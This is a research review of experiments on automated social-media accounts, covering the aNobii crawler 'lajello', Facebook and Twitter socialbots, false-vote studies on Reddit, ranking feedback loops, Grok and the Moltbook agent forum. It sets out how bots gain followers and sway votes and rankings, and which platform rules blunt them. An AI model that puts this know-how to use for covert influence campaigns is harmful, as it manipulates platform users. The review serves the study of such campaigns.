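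Part of this difference may arise because the immovable manipulators posted more. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues raised their activity to the maximum but gave the persuadable manipulators a smaller increase, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of stubbornness from that of a larger share of attention. One countermeasure suggests that attention share matters: making every member more active reduced the manipulators' effect, because their posts then made up less of what people read. None of the countermeasures fully undid the manipulation. The manipulators also pushed members further in whichever direction they already leaned, which is a different task from persuading a whole community to adopt one view.

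An operator could run several accounts instead of one. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, this makes no difference unless the extra accounts increase the operator's total share of attention, because only that total enters the formula. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (Usman and Williamson, 2026) tested this by holding exposure equal. Twelve language-model agents discussed a platform policy question for six rounds. After the first round, each agent saw five posts at a time, one of them from an attacker. In some trials one account wrote all the attacking posts, and in others four accounts took turns.

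Four accounts had no reliable advantage over one. On a stance scale from −3 to 3, they moved opinion 0.06 further than one account did among four smaller models, and 0.04 less far among three larger ones. Both differences could be due to chance. The experiment covered 112 matched comparisons, so a large advantage would probably have shown up. But no agent saw two attackers agree in the same round, which is when extra accounts should help most if people wait for several others before they act. The result therefore supports the formula for opinions but does not rule out an advantage for groups of accounts in complex contagion.

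### What simulated people leave out

Usman and Williamson state that claims about human platforms need human evidence, and Nasim and Fay limit their conclusions to artificial populations. One reason for this caution is that language models agree too easily. Even without a campaign, opinions in Nasim and Fay's communities lost 29% to 45% of their variance. They cite a benchmark built from human discussions of more than a hundred topics, in which models playing human roles converged more than the people had. A simulated population therefore probably overstates how far one account could move a real community, at least when the account argues for something the model already tends to accept.

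Nasim and Fay's agents also have no private opinions. The text an agent writes is both what it believes and what the others read, so no agent can stay silent or pretend to agree with the group. Researchers therefore can't use this kind of simulation to distinguish a community that has changed its mind from one that has only changed what it says.

In a simulation, the value of a reflects the model's training, the wording of the prompt and how much of the earlier conversation the prompt includes. But a person's attachment to an opinion may come from experience, friendships or a job, and can vary by subject. To use the attention-share formula for a real community, researchers would have to estimate a from its members.

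Finally, the simulations guarantee the account an audience. Nasim and Fay's agents read every campaign message addressed to them, and Usman and Williamson reserved a fifth of each feed for the attacker. People on a real site can scroll past an account, mute it or block it. If everyone does, w is zero and the formula predicts no shift, however stubborn the account is.

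## An account with an empty profile that became popular

The aNobii crawler had no followers at the start and posted nothing. Its case therefore tests whether an account can get attention without a place in the network, and whether it can then use that attention to change what people do. The models take these things for granted or leave them out. Aiello and colleagues studied the first question by letting the crawler keep visiting pages silently, and then the second by having it ask members for something.

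### The site and the crawler

aNobii started in Hong Kong in 2005 and caught on mainly in Italy, home to about 60% of its members. They listed the books they had read, reviewed them and joined discussion groups. Each profile had a public wall on which anyone could write. A member who linked to somebody received news of that person's library, but the site didn't tell the other person about the link. Many links were mutual all the same. Aiello, Barrat and colleagues (2010), in *Link creation and profile alignment in the aNobii social network*, put this down to members' habit of introducing themselves on the walls of people they had just added.

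Starting in September 2009, the research team copied the network about once a fortnight. Their crawler started from one member and followed links and wall messages to others until it found no new pages. Some parts of profiles were visible only to registered members, so the team opened an account for the crawler. The account automatically took the name "lajello" from an email address, and the team left its profile blank.

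For the first ten months, members could not see the crawler's visits. After the default settings changed in July 2010, every visit by a logged-in member left an entry in a private guestbook that showed the page's owner the last 30 visitors. The crawler continued as before, but its name now appeared about twice a month in the guestbook of every member it reached. On a page with few visitors, the name could easily stay there until the crawler's next visit.

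### What silent visits achieved

Each round of visits set off a burst of messages on lajello's wall. The number of different people who had written grew at a nearly constant rate, even as the account became better known. In mid-February 2011, after 15 rounds, the researchers stopped the crawler. Hardly anyone wrote until they restarted it in September, when messages resumed at their earlier pace.

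This pause is the strongest evidence in the first part of the experiment. Since the messages stopped and restarted with the visits, we can be fairly sure that the visits caused them. Anyone could read what others had written on the wall, but this prompted very few people to write once the visits had ended, so R in the branching estimate was close to zero.

By the end, lajello had received 2,435 public messages from 1,263 people, more than 200 private messages, and over 66,000 visits to its blank page. Of its 211 incoming links, 125 were "neighbour" links, which the site recommended for people with interesting libraries, and 86 were "friend" links, meant for people one knew in real life. In December 2011, more people had written to the account than to any other member except a well-known writer, and it ranked 28th by number of messages received. It was among the 0.3% of members with the most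 incoming links, and in the top 1% to 4% on measures that give extra weight to links and messages from prominent members.

Lajello ranked near the top even though few members linked or wrote to it. The network had about 180,000 members by November 2011, so fewer than 1% had ever written to lajello, and there was one link to it for every 850 members. Averages in *Link creation and information spreading over social and communication ties* (Aiello, Barrat and colleagues, 2012) imply that members had exchanged roughly a million public messages by April 2011, of which about one in 500 was addressed to lajello. An account can rank highly with so small a share because most members receive very few messages. Those in the message network averaged 13 each.

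The crawler also received very few public messages per visit. If each of its first 15 rounds reached at least 86,800 members, the size of the network in the team's starting figures, it made at least 1.3 million visits. A person looking at 100 profiles a day would need about 35 years to make that many. The crawler received around 2,000 public messages before it asked anybody for anything, or at most one for every 650 visits. Automation let the account make enough visits to become popular despite this low response rate.

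More than 400 of the public messages, and probably many of the links, arrived after the account had started sending suggestions, so the silent visits alone do not explain the final totals. In March 2011, during the pause, lajello had just over 70 followers, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Quiet socialbot quickly gains a following* (2011), which summarised a *New Scientist* blog post. About two thirds of the 211 links therefore came later, and some of those may have been responses to the suggestions and the argument they caused.

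### Asking members to act

When *New Scientist* covered the account, Aiello was still wondering how many members would start reading a book if lajello recommended it. The team eventually asked members to add another member as a neighbour instead. They expected a social request to get more people talking, and it also let them test a contact-recommendation program on real people.

Adding a neighbour was a small favour, and members could later remove the link. It was an action rather than a change of opinion, although it may also have affected what people read. *Link creation and information spreading over social and communication ties* found that two members' libraries became noticeably more alike soon after one linked to the other.

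The team listed every Italian member who had written on lajello's wall, and an equal number of Italians, picked at random, who had not written but had at least ten books in their libraries. A random half of this pool received a computed suggestion. The program looked at the contacts of each member's contacts and chose the most promising one, judging by shared contacts, similar libraries and common groups. In an earlier test on pairs of members, some of whom had later linked, it would have ranked a pair that linked above one that didn't 82% of the time. The other half of the pool received the name of a random member. For a quarter of all these pairs, the team also sent the reverse suggestion, so that both people received each other's name. This made five groups of about 600 suggestions, or roughly 3,000 in total:

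- computed suggestions to people who had written to lajello
- random suggestions to people who had written to lajello
- computed suggestions to people who had not
- random suggestions to people who had not
- reverse suggestions.

lajello posted them on the members' public walls during the night of 8 November 2011, in Italian and with varied wording. Over the next 36 hours, members wrote more than 400 messages on its own wall, with a peak about ten times as high as any before. Shortly afterwards, the site's administrators suspended the account and deleted all the suggestions.

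### What the 52% measures

Aiello and colleagues report a success rate of 52%, but this covers only the 361 people who created at least one link in those 36 hours. About 190 of them followed lajello's suggestion, which is roughly 6% of the suggestions sent.

The 52% also depends on how many unrelated links people made. If the same 190 people had followed their suggestions and nobody else had added a contact, the rate would have been 100%, although the account would have had the same effect.

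The researchers also report that 11% of the successful suggestions were random ones. This allows a rough estimate for each kind.

| Suggestions | Sent | Followed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,000 | 190 | 6% |
| Computed or reverse | 1,800 | 170 | 9% |
| Random | 1,200 | 20 | 2% |

The random suggestions better show how far the account could steer people. The computed suggestions named people whom recipients were already fairly likely to want as contacts, and an operator with their own goal can't count on that. When lajello suggested an arbitrary stranger, about one recipient in 60 added that person. This estimate is based on only about 20 people who did so, and the true rate could easily be half or twice as high.

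### Would these links have formed anyway?

Some of the people who followed a suggestion might have added the same contact without it, and the team did not compare them with a group that received no message. But earlier data from the site suggest that very few would have.

We wouldn't expect any of 1,200 randomly suggested pairs to link by coincidence within 36 hours, even allowing for aNobii's growth and for the fact that Italians mostly linked to other Italians. In each of five earlier 15-day periods, existing members made between 9,300 and 12,500 new links to one another, or about a thousand every 36 hours. The site had some 87,000 members, so more than seven billion links were possible.

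Computed suggestions are more likely to match links people were going to make anyway. *Link creation and information spreading over social and communication ties* tested a similar program by comparing its picks with the links members later made unprompted. These members were unusually active, each making at least 20 new links to contacts of contacts over 75 days, yet fewer than 10% of the program's picks matched a link they made in that time. At an even rate, that is at most 0.2% in 36 hours, or about four of the 1,800 computed and reverse suggestions, whereas the people who received those suggestions followed about 170 of them.

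The messages therefore almost certainly caused most of the links, which makes this influence and not just popularity.

### Did popularity make the difference?

Aiello and colleagues conclude that an untrusted account can be influential if it is popular enough. Their main evidence is that computed suggestions worked far better on people who had written to lajello than on people who hadn't. They interpret this as a sign that the account was more persuasive to members who were more aware of it.

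This comparison is weakened by the fact that people chose whether to write. People who write on a silent stranger's wall are probably more sociable than the average member, and may be quicker to add a contact whoever suggests it. The same team's studies of aNobii show that members who are active in one way tend to be active in others. Requiring the non-writers to have ten books excluded people who had barely used the site, but it didn't make the two groups equally sociable. The crawler had also visited members whether or not they wrote, so many non-writers had presumably seen its name too. The difference between computed and random suggestions is much more trustworthy, because the team assigned those by chance.

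The messages also all came from one account, so we can't rule out that a polite, personal suggestion from any unknown account would have done equally well. Sending half of them from a new account would have shown how much sixteen months of fame added to the response. Ferrara and colleagues call the account's influence unintentional. That is true of its popularity, but the links came from a deliberate campaign.

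Part of the effect also came from members talking to one another. Suggestions were more likely to succeed when each person had received the other's name, mainly because one often contacted the other and they agreed to link. All the messages were on public walls, so members could see who else had received them and how they reacted. The 190 decisions were therefore not independent responses to lajello, and some people may have joined in because the messages had become an event.

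The early suspension probably lowered the count, because members who didn't log in during those 36 hours had no chance to respond before the suggestions disappeared. The period was also too short to show how many of the new links lasted. More recent experiments have tested openly labelled machines, but this one did not, since many members took lajello for a person.

### Quarrels and imitators

Three of the researchers labelled every message on lajello's wall as positive, neutral or negative, and settled disagreements by majority vote. On average, 59% were positive and 16% negative. The first visitors mostly welcomed the newcomer. As the visits continued and the profile stayed blank, people began to ask for an explanation, and a small but growing number became hostile. Several wrote that they felt watched, although the crawler read only what any other member could see. Opinion was most divided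 in the last 400 messages, after the suggestions had gone out.

Members set up seven groups about the account, two of them right after the suggestions. "Nessuno tocchi lajello" ("Hands off lajello") attracted 102 members, and "I consigli (non richiesti) di lajello" ("The unrequested suggestions of lajello") attracted 72 critics. Among the members of these two groups, 74% of links joined people on the same side, compared with 52% when the researchers rewired the links at random. For wall messages, the figures were 71% and 49%.

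Aiello and colleagues also ran a program that finds tightly linked clusters without using data on which side people had taken. The clusters matched people's sides for 80% of members in the network of links and 72% in the network of messages. From this, they conclude that the split followed existing social divisions, which lajello exposed.

The clustering is clear, but the matching figures overstate how closely the clusters correspond to the two groups. Assigning everyone to the larger group would be right for 59% of members. The program also found more than two clusters, and the researchers merged them according to which group most of each cluster's members belonged to, so the memberships they were trying to predict helped produce the match. The clustering could also have arisen without an old disagreement, if people joined the group their friends had joined, as they might with any new group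 on the site.

Without the account, members would not have founded groups, written to one another about lajello or taken sides in the quarrel. But the researchers didn't choose the subject of the quarrel or which side would attract more people. The two groups also had at most 174 members between them, about 0.1% of the site's users.

The team also found imitators by searching for wall messages that mentioned lajello. These members had created blank accounts that silently visited other people's pages, and the accounts soon began to receive messages too. This suggests that the visits mattered more than anything peculiar to the original account. But people who wrote to the imitators mentioned lajello, and the first account's fame probably helped the later ones, so this isn't an independent repetition of the experiment.

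### Early experiments with human-like profiles

Around the same time, Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues (2011) tested accounts designed to look like people. In *The Socialbot Network*, they ran 102 such accounts on Facebook for eight weeks. Each had a name and an attractive photograph, and posted quotations as status updates. The accounts first sent friend requests to 5,053 people chosen at random, of whom 19.3% accepted. The acceptance rate was 22.3% for accounts posing as women and 15.9% for those posing as men. The accounts then sent requests to 3,517 friends of the people who had accepted, and 54.6% of these friends accepted. Among people who shared eleven or more friends with the account, about 80% accepted.

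These accounts built their own position in the network, and that position seems to have helped them a great deal. But the two sets of people differed in more than the number of mutual friends. People in the second set were friends of people who accept requests from strangers, and may have been more open to strangers themselves.

Appearing human also affected whether an account stayed online. In a pilot with 15 accounts that didn't post updates or befriend one another first, Facebook blocked 93%. In the main experiment, it blocked 20 of the 102 accounts after users reported them as spam. lajello had no posts or profile photo, yet it lasted on aNobii for sixteen months after its visits became visible. It wasn't sending requests during that time, and the administrators removed it soon after it started asking people to do things.

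For *Reverse Engineering Socialbot Infiltration Strategies in Twitter* (2014), Freitas, Ghosh and colleagues ran 120 Twitter accounts for 30 days. They varied the gender on each profile, how often the account was active, how it produced its posts and whom it tried to reach. The accounts gained 4,999 follows from 1,952 people, and 1,187 people replied to, mentioned, reposted or favourited them. Twitter suspended 38 of the accounts.

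Activity mattered most for gaining followers, explaining 49% to 73% of the variation in follower numbers, depending on the target group. Gender explained 4% to 21%. The more active accounts acted about every half hour on average, and the others about every hour. The quality of the writing mattered little. Half of the accounts wrote some of their posts with a simple program that strung together words from other people's tweets, often into nonsense. These accounts got more replies and reposts than those that only copied real tweets.

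This fits what happened on aNobii, where frequent contact was enough even though the profile was empty. But the percentages depend on which settings the researchers compared. Freitas and colleagues gave every account a name, a biography and a photograph so that it would not look empty. Neither they nor Boshmaf and colleagues compared blank profiles with complete ones, and the profile might have had a much larger effect if they had.

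Both experiments counted friends, followers and reactions, so they measured popularity and a willingness to connect. lajello went further by suggesting that members do something involving a third person. Freitas and colleagues wrote that it was still unclear whether such bots could influence people's decisions about products, brands or political candidates.

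## How platform rules hand an account attention

The aNobii crawler got its audience from a single rule, which showed members who had visited their pages. Other rules can also bring attention to an account that nobody has chosen to hear from, such as those that notify people of new followers, rank posts by votes, recommend posts from strangers or reserve a place for the site's own account. An account can also gain attention by joining before others.

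### Notices and returned favours

When one account follows another on Twitter, now called X, the site notifies the other person, who may follow back. Que, Rajagopalan and Zaman (2018), in *Penetrating a Social Network*, measured how often people follow back, using accounts that belonged to Moroccan artists. One account posted pictures for a week without contacting anybody, and nobody responded. Another followed people who had mentioned art or Morocco in a tweet, and about 14% of them followed it back. Each account that contacted people reached only 150 to 220, so the usual rate could be five percentage points higher or lower. One silent account is also weak evidence, but it fits what happened on aNobii, where messages stopped when the visits stopped.

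Few of the aNobii crawler's visits brought a message, perhaps because writing on a stranger's wall takes more effort than clicking once to follow back.

Details in the profile change the follow-back rate, but not by enough to stop an account from gaining followers by following people. The American Economic Association's *Bias in academic networking* (2025) describes an experiment in which Ajzenman, Ferman and Sant'Anna created 80 fictional economics students on Twitter and had them follow 6,920 users. The follow-back rate ranged from 14.4% for Black men at lower-ranked universities to 23.9% for White women at top-ranked ones. That gap is a serious disadvantage for real students, but even the lowest rate is about one user in seven.

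Politics matters more. Martel, Mosleh and colleagues (2024), in *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter*, had human-looking automated accounts follow about 4,000 American users. Some accounts favoured the user's party, some favoured the other party, and some were neutral. The researchers also counted how many users blocked the account, which stops it from contacting them or appearing in their feed. The differences and ratios they report imply roughly these rates:

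| Account's politics | Users who followed back | Users who blocked it |
|---|---|---|
| Same party as the user | 17% | 2% |
| Neutral | 12% | 2% |
| Other party | 5% | 9% |

The neutral accounts come closest to an empty profile, since they gave people little to object to. They gained fewer followers than an ally would, but hardly anybody blocked them. But they had names and pictures and reposted news from outlets such as Reuters. None of these experiments tested a blank account, which might do worse.

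Whom an account follows first also affects how many followers it later gains. *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media* describes automated accounts with no political leaning, each of which started by following a different kind of news source. Those that started with strongly partisan sources gained significantly more followers than those that started with centrist ones, and right-leaning sources brought more followers than left-leaning ones.

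A follower may not read an account's posts, but being connected to an account does seem to make people more responsive to it. In a survey experiment in *Promoting engagement with social fact-checks online*, a prior connection with an account raised the share of people who said they would reply to its correction by about eight percentage points. A field experiment in the same work found an effect in the same direction. More replies don't necessarily mean more agreement, since people can reply to a correction to reject it.

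Sites can weaken this route by limiting how many people an account may follow. For an earlier experiment, *Shared partisanship dramatically increases social tie formation in a Twitter field experiment* (2021), Mosleh, Martel and colleagues planned to follow 6,000 users over two weeks. Twitter stopped their accounts from following anyone else after two days, when they had reached 842. Users were nearly three times as likely to follow back an account that shared their politics, and about one in ten followed back overall. At that rate, the limit cut the expected number of new followers from around 570 to around 80.

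A site could also stop sending the notices. Nobody tried this in these experiments, but people would be unlikely to return favours they didn't know about.

### One early vote

On many forums, readers vote posts and comments up or down, and later readers see the score so far. In *Social influence bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor reported a five-month experiment on a news site that tested the effect of a slightly wrong starting score. Of 101,281 comments, they randomly chose some to receive one false upvote when new and others to receive one false downvote, and used the rest as a comparison.

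The next person to see a comment with a false upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it, according to MIT News, and its final rating was 25% higher on average. False downvotes attracted more downvotes, but they also attracted upvotes from people who seemed to want to correct them, and the two effects cancelled out. Upvotes led to more upvotes on stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on those about economics, IT or general news.

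A false vote could work by drawing in different voters or by changing how the same people vote. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, reports that the false votes increased voting in general, with little sign that they attracted especially positive people, but did change the proportion of upvotes that the same groups of users gave. Taylor calls this "opinion change", but the researchers observed only voting, and somebody may upvote a comment because others have, even if they think no better of it.

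The Pólya urn, a standard model in probability, shows how a single vote can still matter after thousands of others. An urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. Somebody draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The balls stand for votes on two rival posts, and each draw stands for a reader choosing one of the posts, with a probability proportional to the votes it already has. The post with more votes is therefore more likely to get the next one, an effect sociologists call cumulative advantage.

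Now suppose the urn starts with two red balls and one blue. The next ball is red with probability 2/3, which makes the share of red 3/4, and blue with probability 1/3, which makes it 2/4. The expected share after the draw is

(2/3 × 3/4) + (1/3 × 2/4) = 2/3,

which is what it was before. The same holds for r red balls and b blue ones at every later draw, so the expected final share is always the starting share, r / (r + b). One extra red ball at the start moves it from one half to two thirds, and nothing in the process pulls it back.

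Individual urns can end up far from the average. If an urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball, every final share of red between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If it starts with two red balls and one blue, red finishes ahead three times out of four. An extra red ball has much less effect if it is added later: with 100 balls of each colour already in the urn, it raises the expected share of red only from 50% to 50.2%.

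Readers in this model only follow the votes. Suppose instead that half of them choose on merit between two equally good posts, while the other half still follow the votes. The early lead then slowly shrinks. Starting from 2 to 1, the expected share of red falls to about 52% by the time the urn holds 300 balls, and it keeps falling towards one half.

### What ranking adds

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) tested cumulative advantage with real choices. The researchers recruited 14,341 people to a website where they could play, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others were split into eight "worlds" and also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Because the worlds started out the same and developed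 separately, the researchers could compare eight outcomes for the same songs, whereas a real market produces only one.

In all eight worlds, downloads were more unequal than in the independent group, whose members chose without seeing the counts. The same song could do well in one world and badly in another. The best songs, judged by the independent group's downloads, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. This is roughly what one would expect from an urn model in which some people follow the crowd and others follow their own taste.

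The researchers ran the experiment twice. The first time, the songs appeared in a grid in random order, with their download counts. The second time, they appeared in a single column with the most downloaded at the top. Both inequality and unpredictability were greater in the second version, where the download counts also determined which songs people came across first.

False popularity can become real in such a market. *Leading the Herd astray* reversed the apparent popularity of songs for 12,207 participants. Most songs then moved towards their false popularity, but the reversal did not last across the market as a whole.

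Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, point out that the news site Muchnik and colleagues studied ordered comments by time alone. An upvote there didn't move a comment up the page, so the 25% gain must have come from the visible score. They ran their own experiment on Reddit, which does rank by score. They cast one random vote on each of about 62,000 posts, up to an hour after it appeared, and left another 31,000 alone.

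One upvote raised a post's final score by 11% on average and its chance of reaching 2,000 points by about 25%. A downvote lowered the final score by 5%. In a similar test on more than 96,000 comments, an upvote did not clearly raise the average score, but a downvote lowered it by 37%. A few enormous scores dominate all these averages, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

Unlike readers on the news site, Reddit readers didn't correct false downvotes. Ranking is a likely reason. A comment with a low score appears lower on the page, and by default Reddit shows only the top 200 comments, so fewer people see it and can correct the score. Upvotes may have mattered less than on the news site because Reddit readers had many more items to choose from, but the experiment didn't test that.

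An early vote brings attention to a post, but its author may gain very little. Glenski and Weninger found that more than 99.9% of comments on Reddit were replies to someone the writer had never replied to before. An account whose post does well there reaches many people once, but its next post starts again with almost no votes.

Sites can weaken the advantage by hiding scores for a while or by showing items in random order. Random order gives the fairest measure of what people like, according to *Leveraging Position Bias to Improve Peer Recommendation*, but most of what they then see is uninteresting, and they may not come back. Ranking by popularity shows them better material on the whole, but it turns small early differences into a fixed order.

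### Recommendation to strangers

Many platforms now put posts from accounts that a user doesn't follow into the main feed. Twitter said in 2023 that these posts made up about half of its feed on average. Ranking software typically chooses them by predicting whether the user will like, repost or reply to them. An account without followers can therefore reach a large audience, as long as the first people to see its posts respond.

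Personal feeds are hard to study from outside because they differ from one user to the next. Reddit's r/popular is easier to study because it shows everyone the same list of active posts from nearly all the site's communities. For *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2026), Chan, Choi and colleagues recorded r/popular's top 100 posts every two minutes for eleven months in 2022 and 2023, then analysed a random 10,000 of them.

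Posts that moved up by at least one place received comments at an 8% higher rate over the next two minutes than similar posts that had not risen, and those that climbed five places or more received them at a rate about 10% higher. In turn, getting more than 11 comments in ten minutes raised a post's odds of moving up by about 11% and lowered its odds of moving down by about 12%. Attention thus leads to a better position, which leads to more attention, as it did in the ranked version of the music market.

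Each turn of this loop has a weak effect, but a post stays in the top 100 for about six hours on average, long enough for many turns. Chan and colleagues compared posts of similar age, rank and activity but did not change any post's rank themselves, so breaking news could still have raised both a post's rank and its number of comments.

These figures also cover only posts already in the top 100. Getting onto the list probably matters far more than climbing it. But commenting fell sharply below rank 80, so posts near the bottom of the list gained much less from being on it.

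A site can weaken this route by showing users fewer posts from strangers, or by ignoring how many people have already responded when it chooses which of those posts to show.

### Places the operator reserves

Some accounts don't have to compete for attention. Grok, an assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers inside threads on X when users tag it, and the Chinese platform Weibo has its own comment bot. The operator decides where such an account can appear. Grok's answer can reach everyone reading a thread, including people who don't follow Grok and never asked it anything.

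A simulation suggests that a post's position in the feed affects how much engagement it gets. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) gave 13,835 language-model agents individual profiles and showed them real posts from X over 20 rounds. It tested three ways to increase their engagement with verified news: adding more news posts to the feed, moving news posts to prominent positions, and linking news posts to celebrities. All three increased engagement, and moving posts up had the largest effect.

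Adding posts had an effect in the same direction as in a comparable study of people, and of similar size for a given amount of added news. The comparison doesn't cover the position result, although the music market and r/popular also suggest that people respond to position. If the position result holds, an operator can get an account more attention by placing it well than by having it post more.

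Limits on following and changes to vote ranking would do little to reduce the reach of an account like Grok, because the operator can exempt it from both. Its reach depends more on whether it posts only when someone asks and whether users can hide its answers. Even users who can't easily avoid its answers may read them without being persuaded.

### Arriving first on Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum designed for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. Agents could post, comment and vote, while humans were only supposed to watch. In *Let There Be Claws*, Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) collected 20,040 posts and 192,410 comments by 15,083 accounts from the forum's first twelve days.

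The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 if every account has the same amount to close to 1 if one account has nearly everything. It was 0.601 for posts written and 0.992 for upvotes received, so posting a lot evidently did not guarantee attention. The top 1% of accounts got 97% of the upvotes, and even without them the coefficient for upvotes was 0.786.

Accounts that started posting early received far more upvotes. Price and colleagues divided the accounts into four equal groups by the date of their first post.

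| Time of first post | Average upvotes per account |
|---|---|
| Earliest quarter | 1,692 |
| Second quarter | 33 |
| Third quarter | 16 |
| Latest quarter | 1.9 |

A few very successful accounts inflate the first average. The gap between the medians is much smaller, at 21 for the earliest quarter and 1 for the latest. Early accounts also had longer to collect votes. At a steady rate, an account present for all twelve days would collect twelve times as many votes as one present for a single day, which could explain much of the difference in medians.

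The urn could explain the rest, since early votes would have attracted later ones. But Price and colleagues list other explanations that their data can't rule out. Early accounts had less competition, and they may have had more skilled operators and been promoted by the platform. To separate these causes, researchers would have to assign starting dates or early votes at random, as the experiments on Reddit and the news site did with votes.

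The vote counts are doubtful too. One post received 886,840 upvotes, nearly 60 times the number of accounts that Price and colleagues saw posting or commenting. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that security researchers found about 17,000 human accounts controlling the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed. One person could register hundreds of agents, so many upvotes may have come from automatic voting by mass-registered accounts. If so, the coefficient of 0.992 partly measures who could produce the most votes.

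Accounts on Moltbook gained almost no attention from returned favours. When one account had commented on another's posts, the other had also commented on its posts in only about 1% of cases. The data include at most 100 comments per post, so the true figure may be somewhat higher. On aNobii, more than half of all links were mutual, although a link is easier to return than a comment. Li found that 85.9% of first contacts between agents happened because one came across the other's new post. Following or visiting others to gain attention relies on people's habit of following back or greeting visitors, and could achieve nothing among agents.

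### Who was behind the popular posts

Moltbook became famous for posts in which agents seemed to claim consciousness, start a religion and declare war on humanity. Li examined 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from the first two weeks and concluded that people were behind most of this material. If that is right, most of it is not evidence that automated accounts can win a huge audience without human help.

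The method uses the timing of posts to estimate whether a human influenced an account. Many of the agents ran on software called OpenClaw, which wakes them at intervals of four hours or more to check the site and decide whether to post. An agent left to itself should therefore post at fairly regular intervals, while a person can tell it to post at any moment. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between each account's posts by their average, then classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were classed as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced.

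Li then traced six viral themes to the accounts that started them. None began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four began with accounts that showed signs of human involvement, such as irregular timing, one came from the platform's own design, and one had an unclear origin.

Irregular timing doesn't prove that a person was giving orders, since technical faults or an agent's own decisions about when to post could also cause it. Li's main check used a security failure that took the site offline for 44 hours and forced owners to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours afterwards, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% of accounts overall. This shows that such accounts had attentive owners, which fits Li's reading but doesn't establish who wrote the posts. A separate check for promotional language and similar signs of human involvement found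 no relation to timing.

Outside attention to Moltbook came largely from people sharing screenshots, and some of the most widely shared ones led back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed on the site. The evidence is still enough to rule out the idea that agents became famous there simply through their own efforts.

The platform's operator also influenced which posts got attention, without changing any votes. Its instruction file for agents suggested what to post, and posts that followed the suggestions received 4.9 times as much engagement as others. The suggestions may have been better than what agents came up with alone, or other agents may have responded because they had read the same file.

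High-volume commenting was easier to stop. At one point, four accounts that posted within a second of one another produced 32% of all comments on Moltbook. After the platform intervened, their share fell to 0.5%. Li's figures measure only how much these accounts wrote, and other agents may have ignored most of it.

### Six changes to the rules

Each of these routes tends to favour accounts that already have attention. *Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) used a simulation to test whether changing the rules could spread attention more evenly. In it, 500 language-model agents with backgrounds taken from a survey of American voters could post, repost and follow one another for 10,000 steps. Each agent saw ten posts at a time, five from accounts it followed and five from strangers, chosen largely by how often others had reposted them.

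In the baseline version, the Gini coefficient was 0.83 for followers and 0.94 for reposts, and the top tenth of accounts had 75% to 80% of all followers. Agents with more extreme politics got slightly more followers (correlation 0.11) and reposts (0.09). The researchers then made six changes, one at a time, and ran each version five times.

| Change | Followers of the most-followed account | Other effects |
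|---|---|---|
| None | 203 | |
| Show strangers' posts in order of time | 56 | Extreme accounts gain a larger advantage |
| Favour posts with fewer reposts | 132 | No measurable effect on political division |
| Favour posts from political opponents | 188 | Little change |
| Favour constructive posts | 168 | Extreme accounts lose much of their advantage, but attention overall is slightly less equal |
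| Hide follower and repost counts | 190 | Agents follow and repost more |
| Hide biographies | 192 | Little change |

Showing posts in chronological order had by far the largest effect on inequality. The Gini coefficient fell to 0.51 for followers and 0.73 for reposts, because a popular post no longer reached more strangers than an unpopular one. But the advantage of extreme accounts grew, perhaps because their posts stood out more among ordinary ones. Favouring constructive posts reduced that advantage but concentrated attention on the few posts that scored well.

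Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the problems may lie in the basic structure of social media rather than in its algorithms, because the problems appeared in such a simple model. That is hard to reconcile with their result for chronological order. The unchanged version already used a simple recommendation algorithm to select the five popular posts from strangers, and removing it cut the largest following by almost three quarters. Their conclusion is stronger for political division, which chronological order did not reduce.

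Hiding the counts had little effect in this simulation, although visible counts clearly affected people in the experiments with votes and songs. This is probably because the simulated site still chose posts by their reposts, so popular accounts kept their better position even when the counts were hidden. In the music market, by contrast, the independent listeners saw neither counts nor a ranking. Language models may also be less influenced than people by what others have chosen, or may respond to the numbers differently.

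Larooij and Törnberg's simulation picked a random agent to act at each step, so no account could post much more than the others. On a real site, an automated account can, and a chronological feed would help it. The prolific account described earlier writes about 9% of all posts in its community. If strangers' posts filled half of every feed in chronological order, that account would take up about 4.5% of what a typical member sees, even with no followers or votes. Limiting every account to ten times the normal posting rate would reduce this to about 0.5%. A site that stops ranking by popularity therefore also needs to limit posting, or it may shift the advantage from popular accounts to automated ones.

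## Whether people follow an agent they know is a machine

A site's rules can ensure that everyone sees an automated account, but they can't make people act on what it writes. Many aNobii members thought the crawler was a person, but researchers have since tested agents that people knew were machines. Tests on live platforms mostly measure attention and action, while almost all the evidence about opinion comes from experiments in which researchers pay people to read a message or hold a conversation.

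### Awards from a bot on Reddit

*A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026) compared an account that introduced itself with "I'm a bot, beep boop" with one that looked like an ordinary user's. Neither account hinted at an age or gender. Between April 2025 and January 2026, the researchers gave out awards on 12 large Reddit forums for advice and general knowledge. They picked 2,442 recent posts and comments by fairly inexperienced users and divided them at random into nine groups of about 270. One group received nothing. Users in the other eight received a badge worth a dollar and a short message from one of the two accounts. The message praised the user's reasoning, empathy or moral integrity, or explained that the post had won a lottery.

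People were more likely to reply to the apparent person than to the bot, and too few replied to the bot for the researchers to compare its four messages. Over the next 12 hours, none of the eight awards clearly led people to post more than those who had received nothing.

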